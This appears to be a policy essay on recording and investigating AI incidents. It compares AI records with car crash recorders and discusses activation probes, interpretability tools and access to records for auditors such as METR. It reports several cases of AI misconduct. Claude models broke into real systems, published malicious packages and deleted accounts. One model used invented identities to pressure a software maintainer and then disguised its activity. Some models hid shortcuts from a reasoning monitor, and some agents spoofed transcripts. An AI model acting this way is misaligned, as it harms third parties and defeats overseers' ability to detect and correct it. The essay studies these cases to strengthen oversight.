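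Boxo and colleagues trained a probe to detect deception, removed the direction it used from the activations, and trained another on what remained, repeating this until new probes stopped working. They found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that encoded deception, depending on the model. So even if one probe gives a low score, another might find signs of deception in the same activations. In September 2026, researchers were still studying how well these probes work on data unlike their training examples, as in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026).

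### New kinds of input and new versions of the model

A probe can fail badly when the inputs change. In Google's tests, the linear probe with plain averaging missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and nearly all of those in long prompts. A developer that tested it only on short prompts would not have found the second failure. New products cause the same problem, because an agent that reads whole code repositories sends the model very different inputs than a chat service does.

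In the high-stakes study, as few as 32 labelled examples from the target dataset improved the probes significantly, and with more examples the probes outperformed the best language model that had only been given instructions. To get such examples for a deployed system, a developer would have to read and label some real conversations. A duty to keep probes accurate would therefore involve some access to users' data, even if no incident had occurred.

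Updating the model also affects the probe, because the probe's weights were fitted to the old model's activations. The new model may produce a longer list of activations, and even if the length stays the same, the 500th number may not mean what it did before. Anthropic's researchers used activations from Claude Sonnet 4 in their experiments and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the system that guards that model. An old probe might still work reasonably well after a small update, but the developer has to test it again to find out.

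A rule could therefore require a new test whenever the developer changes the model, moves it into a different kind of product or greatly extends the length of input it accepts. A probe probably needs retesting even after a model update made for unrelated reasons, because the update can alter the numbers the probe takes as input. For frontier models, this could mean several tests a year.

People who try to evade a probe may succeed, which is one reason McKenzie and colleagues recommend probes only as part of a layered defence.

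### Training a model against its monitor

A monitor can also stop being useful if developers train the model to produce better readings. In October 2026, Google reported an accidental case involving written reasoning. During training, a penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts, such as satisfying the grader without doing the work, was wrongly applied to the reasoning it wrote.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes one small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

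Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable Google run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline. A small run can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model, but the direction is clear. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

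Although this case concerned text, it is a reason for caution about probes, because a developer could similarly penalise a model during training for high probe scores. The model might stop the unwanted behaviour, or it might keep the behaviour and represent it in a way the probe doesn't detect. The second outcome is plausible because Boxo and colleagues found many directions, and a change in one could leave the others intact.

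A badly designed probing duty could encourage developers to train against the probe. If a regulator penalised high scores, developers could lower them this way, and the regulator might mistake the drop for an improvement in safety. A rule could bar developers from using the required probe's scores in training. An outside evaluator could also keep a separate probe that the developer never sees. If scores fell on the developer's probe but not on the evaluator's, that would be a reason to investigate.

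### Anthropic's assessment in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it would concentrate on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, instead of its earlier aim of understanding neural networks completely. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that one reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down how. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

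Monitors that read only text are therefore likely to miss more as models improve, which strengthens the case for monitors that read activations. Lindsey also reports a growing need to explain incidents in which Claude misbehaved, including attacks on real computer systems. Explaining these incidents often depends on knowing what the model was representing internally when it acted.

Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, such as natural language autoencoders, but its team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This judgement concerns hidden misbehaviour by the model, and developers have few confirmed examples of that to test against. The evidence for misuse probes is stronger because developers can collect thousands of harmful requests and measure how many the probes catch. A legislator could reasonably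 require misuse monitoring with a tested error rate now. For hidden misbehaviour, a low score from today's monitors would be a poor reason to relax any other safeguard.

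## How recorded evidence explains an incident

In 2010, US investigators used recorder data to check drivers' claims that their Toyotas had sped up while they were braking. The data showed what the pedals were doing, but not why. In 2026, Anthropic investigated attacks that its Claude models had made on real computer systems during tests. Unlike the Toyota investigators, it could put the same model back in the same situation and change one detail. Most of its conclusions came from those experiments and from ordinary transcripts. Readings of the models' activations supported those conclusions, but only weakly.

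### Fifty-eight Toyotas

Toyota had recalled more than seven million vehicles because a floor mat could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal could stick. Many complaints fitted neither fault. In these, drivers typically reported that the car surged while they were parking and that the brakes seemed to do nothing. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) describes how NASA examined the cars' electronics while NHTSA staff inspected 58 vehicles.

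Before March 2010, NHTSA could not read a Toyota recorder. Toyota said it had only one reader in North America, a prototype, and then supplied more. NHTSA (2011) explains that even with the readers, investigators could check only a small share of complaints. A search of more than 426,000 complaints found 6,687 that probably concerned unintended acceleration. Of these, 2,203 involved Toyotas that could save pre-crash data. The recorders saved nothing if a car surged without hitting anything, and only 579 of the 2,203 complaints involved a crash. Of those, 114 were recent enough for fresh evidence. Inspectors reached 22 of the cars and got data from 21. Most of the other inspections followed reports from police, insurers, journalists or Toyota.

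Six of the 58 inspections produced no usable data. Another 12 incidents turned out not to be unintended acceleration, and one was a trapped pedal. NHTSA attributed the remaining 39 to pedal misapplication, in which a driver who means to brake presses the accelerator instead, or presses both pedals. The recorders showed no braking in 29 of these cases, and braking only in the last second or so in another six. In 35 of the 39, the accelerator stayed down or went further down as the crash approached.

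The table shows readings from three of the cars, including one from the raw data that NHTSA (2011) released separately. The accelerator sensor gives about 0.8 volts when nobody is touching the pedal.

| Approximate time before impact | 5 s | 4 s | 3 s | 2 s | 1 s | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camry, hair salon: accelerator (volts) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 3.71 | 1.37 |
| Camry, hair salon: brake | off | off | off | off | off | off |
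| Camry, car park: accelerator (volts) | 0.78 | 2.73 | 3.48 | 2.70 | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| Camry, car park: brake | off | off | on | on | on | on |
| Lexus, exit ramp: accelerator (volts) | 2.89 | 2.89 | 2.89 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| Lexus, exit ramp: brake | on | on | on | on | on | on |

The first driver was pulling into a parking space when his car went through the front of a hair salon. He said his foot was on the brake, but the recorder registered no braking, and the accelerator was fully down about a second before impact.

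The last two readings from the other cars are identical, but NHTSA concluded that the driver in the car park had pressed both pedals and that a floor mat had held down the accelerator of the Lexus. Dirt on the carpet showed where a loose all-weather mat had lain, and inspectors used the marks to recreate the trapped pedal. The recorder had saved the pedal's position but not what was holding it there.

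### What the recorders left open

A recorder also can't save a driver's intention, which is part of the definition of pedal misapplication. NHTSA inferred it from the manoeuvre and from what drivers said. NHTSA (2011) judged that 48 of the 58 drivers had meant to brake, in 39 of those cases because the driver claimed to have been braking. The agency therefore accepted what most drivers said they were trying to do, even though it used the recorder to reject their accounts of what their feet did. Its case-by-case tables list the driver's intention as unknown for two of the incidents it classed as misapplication.

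Summaries of the data could also give different impressions. The Los Angeles Times' *Toyota data recorders reveal no new causes of sudden acceleration* (2010) reported an interim count of 14 recorders that showed at least partial braking. NHTSA's final tables show braking in a similar number of cases, but in ten of them they class the braking as late, meaning too late to slow the car much. Canada's transport regulator said its own review of recorder data did not indicate pedal misapplication.

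A dispute over a 2010 Corolla that hit a parked car shows the limits of the data. At impact, its recorder showed the brake on and the accelerator at idle, yet the engine speed had doubled since the previous reading. The owner, Robert Ruginis, took this as proof that the car had accelerated while the driver was braking, and petitioned for an investigation. NHTSA replied in its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015) that the recorder showed only that the brake switch was on at impact, not how hard or how long the driver had braked.

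NHTSA's own explanation relied on an accelerator press that the recorder had missed. The device sampled the data once a second, and the car updated the accelerator reading about twice a second, so a quick press could fall between samples. Tests confirmed that such a press could go unrecorded and still produce the speeds in the record. Engineers also drove the car for more than 2,000 miles without reproducing the surge, and found that less than 20 pounds of force on the brake pedal held it still at full throttle. The recorder data alone fitted both NHTSA's explanation and the owner's, but the tests make NHTSA's much more likely.

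NHTSA's second *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015), published three months later, deals with a similar misreading. The petitioner saw a pattern in three cars that surged after their recorders all showed exactly 3.7 mph. The recorder rounded speeds down to the nearest 2 km/h, so any speed from 6.0 to 7.9 km/h appeared as 3.7 mph. He also suspected electrical noise in the pedal sensor. The recorder could not independently check the car's control modules because it took its readings from them. NHTSA pointed instead to the pedal's duplicate sensors and to NASA's study, which found that two faults could in theory combine to open the throttle but found no sign that this had happened on the road.

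### Claude models on the real internet

All four incidents in Anthropic's September 2026 assessment happened during security exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, then downloaded the company's user data and deleted an account. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system and later stopped when it recognised a real company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target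 unreachable, tried repeatedly to abandon the task, and then broke into a third party's machine.

Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July and described them as closer to operational failures. In their written reasoning, the models regularly called the internet a simulation, and the company assumed they believed it. In September it withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. It now faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and for being willing to risk harm to finish a task.

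### Questioning and rerunning the model

The researchers first examined Mythos 5's written reasoning. The model described 72% of its tool results as part of the simulation, did not address whether they were real in 27%, and clearly called them real in only three cases, about 1%. The researchers then showed the same results, one at a time and without the earlier conversation, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the copies were asked directly whether the results were real, while the original model could ignore the question. But the original model had called most of the results simulated, so the gap is good evidence that the earlier conversation changed how it interpreted them.

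To ask follow-up questions, the researchers cut off the transcript at a chosen point, inserted a question and let the model answer. Shortly after committing to its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400. When the researchers described a question as a private note that operators would not read, acknowledgements of possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. These answers are new outputs, so they may not explain why the model acted as it did.

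Resampling is a more direct test of causes. The researchers edited the transcript, let the model continue from that point many times and counted how often it took the harmful action. When they strengthened the signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of runs that acknowledged the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but about 45% of runs went ahead either way. When they instead added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, no run uploaded the package by the original route, although 22% looked for a simulated way to do it.

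A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier. The researchers suspect that the model's own recent actions made it more likely to continue.

Resampling also changed the interpretation of the other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. When the researchers reran the moment at which the research model had decided to stop, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the outcome that looks reassuring in the transcript may have been lucky. In the other incident, Opus 4.7 had written that its target was real, and further evidence of this barely changed its behaviour. A notice that access was not permitted cut its rate of action against the target from about 69% to 23%, and an instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The model seems to have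 acted on the belief that it had permission.

These experiments are limited because another Claude model simulated the tools' replies in the longer runs, and each run began with a transcript that contained the original model's earlier conduct.

### How an NLA turns activations into sentences

Anthropic also examined activations, mainly with natural language autoencoders (NLAs). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the pair of models in an NLA learns.

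1. The researchers take an activation *h* from one layer of the model they want to study.
2. A copy of that model, the verbaliser, receives *h* and writes a description of it in words.
3. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces its own version of the activation, *ĥ*.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between the two, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

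The measure of success is the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the share is 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description earns a good score if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it, whether or not the description is true. An NLA given a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. The wrong name could still help the reconstructor because it points to the right dynasty, so training would do little to remove it. The verbaliser is also first trained to imitate text summaries written by another Claude model, so it writes fluent, specific prose even when the activation may not support the details.

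Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these invented details usually stay close to the right theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. They treat the descriptions as leads to check by other means. In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, and the NLA's description suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers confirmed this lead by searching the training data, where they found faulty examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

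Anthropic's other tool was the template lens, or T-lens. It compares an activation with the average activation that precedes a given word in a large collection of text. For example, an activation scores highly for "perhaps" if it closely resembles those that usually come before that word. T-lens scores can't contain an invented story, but a score for a single word is hard to interpret.

### What the activations added

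The T-lens found elevated signals for words of uncertainty, such as "probably", at 11.6% of token positions where Mythos 5's reasoning called its environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The text contained no such hedging. The NLA results were similar. An NLA signal that the environment was real appeared in 44 (19%) of the 234 actions whose reasoning explicitly called it simulated, although the surrounding text did not raise the question. In one example, the model wrote that it had reached a simulated payment page, while the NLA's description was of a real page having loaded.

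The T-lens difference is small, and the assessment gives no control rate to compare with the 19%. A convincing fake payment page would look much like a real one, so "real" in an NLA description might refer to how the page looked rather than what the model had concluded about it. The researchers could test this by running the same NLA on exercises that were actually simulated. If the signal appeared in about 19% of actions there too, it would be weak evidence of hidden doubt.

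The researchers also ran NLAs on Mythos 5's follow-up answers. In 103 (about 4%) of the 2,430 answers that called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation. Because an NLA can describe the same activation differently each time, the researchers counted only answers in which at least three of five attempts mentioned rationalisation across ten or more tokens. They acknowledge that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" might simply summarise the text rather than reveal rationalisation, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

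For the research model, the same test found the signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where the model stopped. If that comparison used only the 15 remaining answers to the same question, it was too small to show much, because at a rate of about 5%, fewer than one of the 15 would contain the signal on average.

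Anthropic calls the Mythos 5 results inconclusive on their own. It puts most trust in written reasoning and follow-up answers, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and is less certain about resampling and interpretability. Its caution is reasonable for NLAs, but Anthropic seems too cautious about resampling. Resampling exposed the gap between what Mythos 5 acknowledged and what it did, and it doesn't require the model to report its own motives accurately.

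The two main findings do not depend on the activation results. The transcripts and reruns show that Mythos 5 misread evidence it could recognise in isolation, and that hints of real harm did not stop it. Activations might have helped most with the narrower question of whether the model privately doubted what it was writing, but the evidence on that remains weak. They did provide a modest reason not to treat the written reasoning as a full account, which would have been useful in July.

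Written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, a Claude model that reviews transcripts afterwards. In a later test, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning led it to classify them as having no real stakes. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. The company's misuse classifiers, which include probes, flagged more than 40% of turns in each of the three transcripts when they scored only the actions. Evaluators turn these classifiers off during security exercises because the classifiers flag so much permitted work. A duty to run probes would therefore have helped here only if it also covered testing.

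### Old transcripts, new activations

The researchers do not state explicitly in the assessment whether they recorded the activations during the original runs or recomputed them in a later replay. Recomputation is much more likely, because they describe applying the tools to transcripts and mention no archive of activations. The activations for the follow-up answers must have been produced after the original runs, because those answers did not exist until the researchers asked the questions.

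The investigation shows how much a developer can learn from full transcripts and a working copy of the model. Anthropic put follow-up questions to an early, unreleased version of Opus 4.6 months after that version's incident in January 2026, so the company must have kept the weights. A retention rule that covered only released models would not have guaranteed this.

The case also shows how much compaction can affect a replay. The software twice replaced earlier parts of Mythos 5's session with a summary. After the second summary, the share of answers acknowledging real-world impact rose from near zero to about 40%.

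### Finding the right transcripts

Anthropic had good records but did not find all the incidents in them at first. In July it scanned about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. To save time, it relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from tests where Claude also had internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation group. It contained the fourth incident, in a transcript that was by then about seven months old.

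The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. It first filtered them for simple signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that matched. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The search found all four incidents, which is encouraging, but four is a small test. A search that caught only half of such incidents, each independently, would still find all four one time in 16. The company also knew about these incidents when it designed the search. A better check would be to plant realistic examples among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

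After a car crash, investigators usually know which recorder to read. For AI agents, a record of whether each session could reach the internet and which outside systems it contacted would have made the first search much easier. That information comes from the network and requires no access to activations. It would also have shown that there was an internet connection, contrary to the exercise's instructions.

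### The UK institute's July incident

Network data exposed another incident within days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was running a security exercise with internet access deliberately on and the developers' misuse filters off. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving through a network that hides the source of traffic, and they stopped the tests within an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

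AISI reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

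One agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. These runs were connected through an outside website. A developer that linked sessions only by customer account could miss a similar connection between two customers' agents.

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This might explain part of the behaviour, but AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

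Anthropic's September assessment recreated behaviour from this incident and Anthropic's own in simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. It did not examine AISI's transcripts. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into another organisation's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated tester built the exercises and tried to provoke bad conduct. In every run with such an action, the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, its reasoning treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors.

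The messages and false identities show that Mythos 5 deceived people, even without data on its activations. It is less clear whether the model believed those people were real. The simulated exercises can't settle this, because a model that calls them fake is right, whereas the maintainer in July was a real person.

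## Who may open the record

In the United States, the data in a car's crash recorder belong to the car's owner, and anyone else needs the owner's consent or a specific legal exception to retrieve them. This works fairly well because the owner usually has the recorder too. An AI developer keeps its records on its own servers, and one record may concern a user, the business that deployed the model and a stranger whom the model harmed. Ownership alone can't settle what each of them may see. For now, outside experts mostly need a developer's agreement to see its internal records. The evaluation group METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 suggests that such access can change an expert's conclusions, but the public may never see the evidence behind them.

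### From state laws to the Driver Privacy Act

States legislated first. A 2003 California law required carmakers to disclose the recorder in the owner's manual. It also barred anyone but the owner from retrieving the data without the owner's consent, a court order or another listed reason, such as repairing the car. By 2015, more than a dozen states had laws on recorder data, but no federal standard covered the data's ownership, use or privacy, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* (2015), which recommended a federal bill.

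Congress passed the Driver Privacy Act that December as part of the FAST Act, the same law that ordered the study of recording times. The data became the property of the vehicle's owner or, for a leased vehicle, the lessee. According to the Senate committee, anyone else may retrieve them only in one of five situations:

- A court or an administrative authority with jurisdiction authorises it.
- The owner or lessee consents, or has agreed to a subscription that describes how the data will be retrieved and used.
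- NHTSA needs the data for an investigation or inspection. It may not disclose personal information, except that it may give the vehicle identification number to the manufacturer.
- Someone needs the data to decide whether to send emergency medical help, or to assist it.
- The data are for traffic safety research, and nobody discloses personal information or the vehicle identification number.

These rights belong to whoever owns or leases the car. A person who borrows a car and crashes it does not own the data, and neither does a pedestrian whom the car hits. Both need the owner's consent or a court's help to obtain it. If an insurer writes off the wreck and takes title to it, the insurer seems to acquire the data as well.

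The subscription exception would work poorly for AI. Nearly everyone who uses a commercial model has accepted terms of service, so if acceptance counted as consent, developers could give themselves permission to open the record by writing it into those terms.

### Retrieval tools and the request for a lock

An owner gains little from data that only the manufacturer can read. Even NHTSA had no way to read Toyota's recorders until 2010. Part 563 requires each manufacturer to ensure, by licence or other means, that a tool for retrieving the required data is commercially available within 90 days of the vehicle's first sale. The tool need not retrieve any other data, so a manufacturer can keep additional readings in a proprietary form.

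A tool sold openly can also help people who have no right to the data. In comments on NHTSA's 2026 rule, a vehicle technology group from the engineering association IEEE warned about "secondary predators", who could use a car's diagnostic port to copy or delete data after a crash. The group wanted NHTSA to adopt IEEE 1616.1, a standard that locks the data with encrypted digital keys. The owner would have a key, and so would anyone with a legal exception under the Driver Privacy Act.

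NHTSA declined because the request was outside the scope of its proposal, which concerned the timetable for longer recordings. Adopting the standard would have required a new round of public notice and comment. NHTSA also said that IEEE 1616.1 defines data for a separate log, which records whether a person or a machine was driving. The agency is taking part in UN talks on automated driving that may produce a global rule for such logs. For now, it treats the two devices separately.

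That is a reasonable procedural answer, but it leaves the risk of tampering unassessed. When another commenter asked for limits on third-party access, NHTSA pointed to the Driver Privacy Act, which makes unauthorised retrieval illegal but doesn't physically prevent it. An owner may therefore never discover that someone has copied the data.

A user could export the text of an AI session as an ordinary file, with no special tool, but could do little with the activations without the model. The closest equivalent to a retrieval tool would be a replay service, in which the developer would have to rerun a saved session for anyone with a legal right to the result. A law that gave users ownership of the activations without such a service would repeat the problem that Part 563 solved.

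### Anonymous data in Europe

The EU controls access partly by limiting what the recorder can save. Article 6 of Regulation 2019/2144 requires the recorder to work as a closed loop, anonymise its data and protect them against manipulation. It must not be able to store the last four digits of the vehicle's serial number, or anything else that could identify the car or its owner. Drivers can't switch the recorder off, and national authorities may receive its data only for accident research and analysis, which includes approving vehicle systems, and only through a standardised interface.

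Removing the serial number protects people best once their data are in a research database. It makes little difference when an investigator connects a reader to a wrecked car, because the investigator already knows which car it is.

The regulation also requires the data to identify the exact type, variant and version of the vehicle, and which safety systems it has. A researcher can therefore study how a particular braking system performed without knowing who was driving. AI records could similarly keep the exact model version and replace the account number with a code. The developer could hold the key to the codes separately, because investigators sometimes need to find other sessions from the same account.

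The code would hide less in an AI record than in a crash record. Speeds and brake readings rarely identify anyone without other information, but a conversation may contain the user's name, employer and medical history, which would remain even if the account number were removed.

### One record and several claimants

Suppose a company's accounts agent reads a forged invoice containing hidden instructions and emails a supplier's bank details to a criminal. An employee gave the agent its task, the company pays for the service, and the supplier has never dealt with the developer. All three have reasons to ask for the record, and so do several people outside the dispute.

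| Claimant | What they need to know | Records that would help | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | What the agent did in their name | Text, tool actions and approvals | May expose the business's confidential instructions to the model |
| Deploying business | Whether its own setup or the model was at fault | The same, plus model version and interventions, and a replay if the cause is disputed | May expose the developer's safeguards |
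| Developer | How to find and fix the fault | Everything saved | May use private data for other purposes or withhold evidence against itself |
| Regulator | The cause, and whether others are in danger | Any level, including activations | Gathers secrets and private data in one place |
| Outside auditor | Whether the records are complete and the probes accurate | Random samples, test replays, probe scores and thresholds | May leak details that help attackers |
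| Researcher | Patterns across many incidents | De-identified text and overall figures | May identify people from the text |
| Injured stranger | What happened to them and who was responsible | Relevant tool actions and an independent finding | May expose an unrelated user's conversation |

If the law made the record the user's property, an employee who had helped a criminal would own the evidence. A court could override that ownership, as it can with a car, but exceptions would soon decide who sees the record more often than ownership would. It would be simpler to give each claimant a right to see particular fields of the record.

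An AI developer has the whole record from the start, whereas a carmaker needs the owner's consent or a legal exception to retrieve crash data. A rule would therefore have to limit what the developer's staff may do with saved sessions, and could require a log of who opened each one and why.

The company in the example can usually learn most of what it needs from the text and tool actions. It may also need to know whether the developer changed the model the week before, or was steering its activations. The developer could confirm either fact without explaining how the change worked. If the company still disputed the cause, it could ask for a replay with the hidden instructions removed.

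Probe scores need tighter control. A user who saw the score after every request could reword a harmful request until its score fell below the threshold. A legitimate user whom the probe has blocked still deserves an explanation, but the developer can give one without revealing the score, by saying that a safety filter stopped the request and offering a human review. Auditors need the scores and thresholds because they can't measure a false positive rate without them.

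Activations can reveal trade secrets even if nobody interprets them. Anyone with the file for one token at one layer can divide its size by the bytes per number to find how many activations the layer produces per token, which leading American developers keep secret. An outsider who needs only a probe's result should therefore receive the score without the file.

The supplier has the weakest position because it may not know that an AI agent sent the email, or whose model the agent used. A rule could require the company to tell the supplier which developer was involved, and require both the company and the developer to stop deleting the relevant sessions. The supplier might then receive a record of the tool actions that concerned its bank details and an independent finding on the cause, without the rest of the employee's conversation. Discovery in a lawsuit could produce more, but only if the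 records still exist.

Researchers could begin with incidents that involved no customer. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript from its internet incident so that others can build on its analysis. Outsiders can use it to check how the company interpreted the model's written reasoning. But they can't recompute the activations without the weights, so they must rely on Anthropic, or someone it gives access to, for evidence about the model's internal state.

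### What METR could see at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four internet incidents independently. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who had permission to share confidential information. The agreement ran for eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it. Anthropic's staff had already found the fourth incident while preparing for the agreement.

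In October, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement that gave a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. According to a Ukrainian news report by Sizov (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

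METR's best-known finding about Anthropic's monitoring came from much narrower access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal risk report from August. The reviewers had agreed to the review before the October terms, so Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it. The company did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

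The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low in July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

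Reading one unredacted document therefore changed an outside expert's view of a safeguard. This is good evidence that published summaries can mislead even when an outsider agrees with their overall conclusion. But the review could not show whether the internal report also left things out, and the public still can't judge the withheld examples.

Wider access did not solve the second problem. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment it could redact any non-public information, a broader scope than the categories announced in October. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it described which kinds of important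 evidence it could and could not discuss.

That evidence concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which competitors would obviously want to know, so incident records might need fewer redactions. The disclosures still help readers judge how much they are taking on trust. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five redacted passages and judged that four protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. A statute could require the same kind of statement whenever a developer removes something from an outside investigator's report.

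METR has also disagreed with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that a financial auditor would probably have to withdraw over such ties. METR's published disagreements are some evidence that it can be critical. Its staffing may also improve, since METR's *Updates* reported about $71 million in new funding commitments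 over six months. But only a law could give METR the power to stay if Anthropic asks it to leave.

Access also varies between companies. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and their raw written reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But the terms allowed a company to withdraw quietly, so a reader can't tell whether a missing company declined to take part or left after an unwelcome finding.

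Outside access also creates security risks. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys, which worked only for public models, and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. METR (2026) says it monitors logs from most of its platforms, escalates alerts left unresolved for 12 hours, and tests its security at least once a year. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's own machines, because they then don't need to keep copies elsewhere.

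### Queries, inspections and escrow

**Queries run by the developer** expose the least information. The investigator specifies an experiment, such as replaying the invoice session 100 times with and without the hidden instructions, and the developer reports how often each outcome occurred. The weights and activations never leave the company, and the cost is low enough to use this method in fairly ordinary disputes.

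The investigator has to trust the developer's results, but can test whether they are reliable. Suppose the investigator saw the results for 20 sessions during an earlier visit and mixes those sessions into a larger request. If the developer falsified 10% of its results at random, the chance that all 20 known results would come back unchanged is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%, so the investigator would catch the developer about 88% of the time. This works only if the developer can't recognise the test sessions, and it offers little protection against a developer that falsifies a single important result.

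**On-site inspection** lets investigators follow evidence they didn't know to ask for. METR spent six unpaid days at OpenAI investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

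METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. An investigator with only those transcripts could have reached the wrong conclusion, and sealing a false transcript would only preserve it. Investigators therefore need to compare transcripts with records that the agents can't change, such as network logs. METR has since argued that developers should protect the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure.

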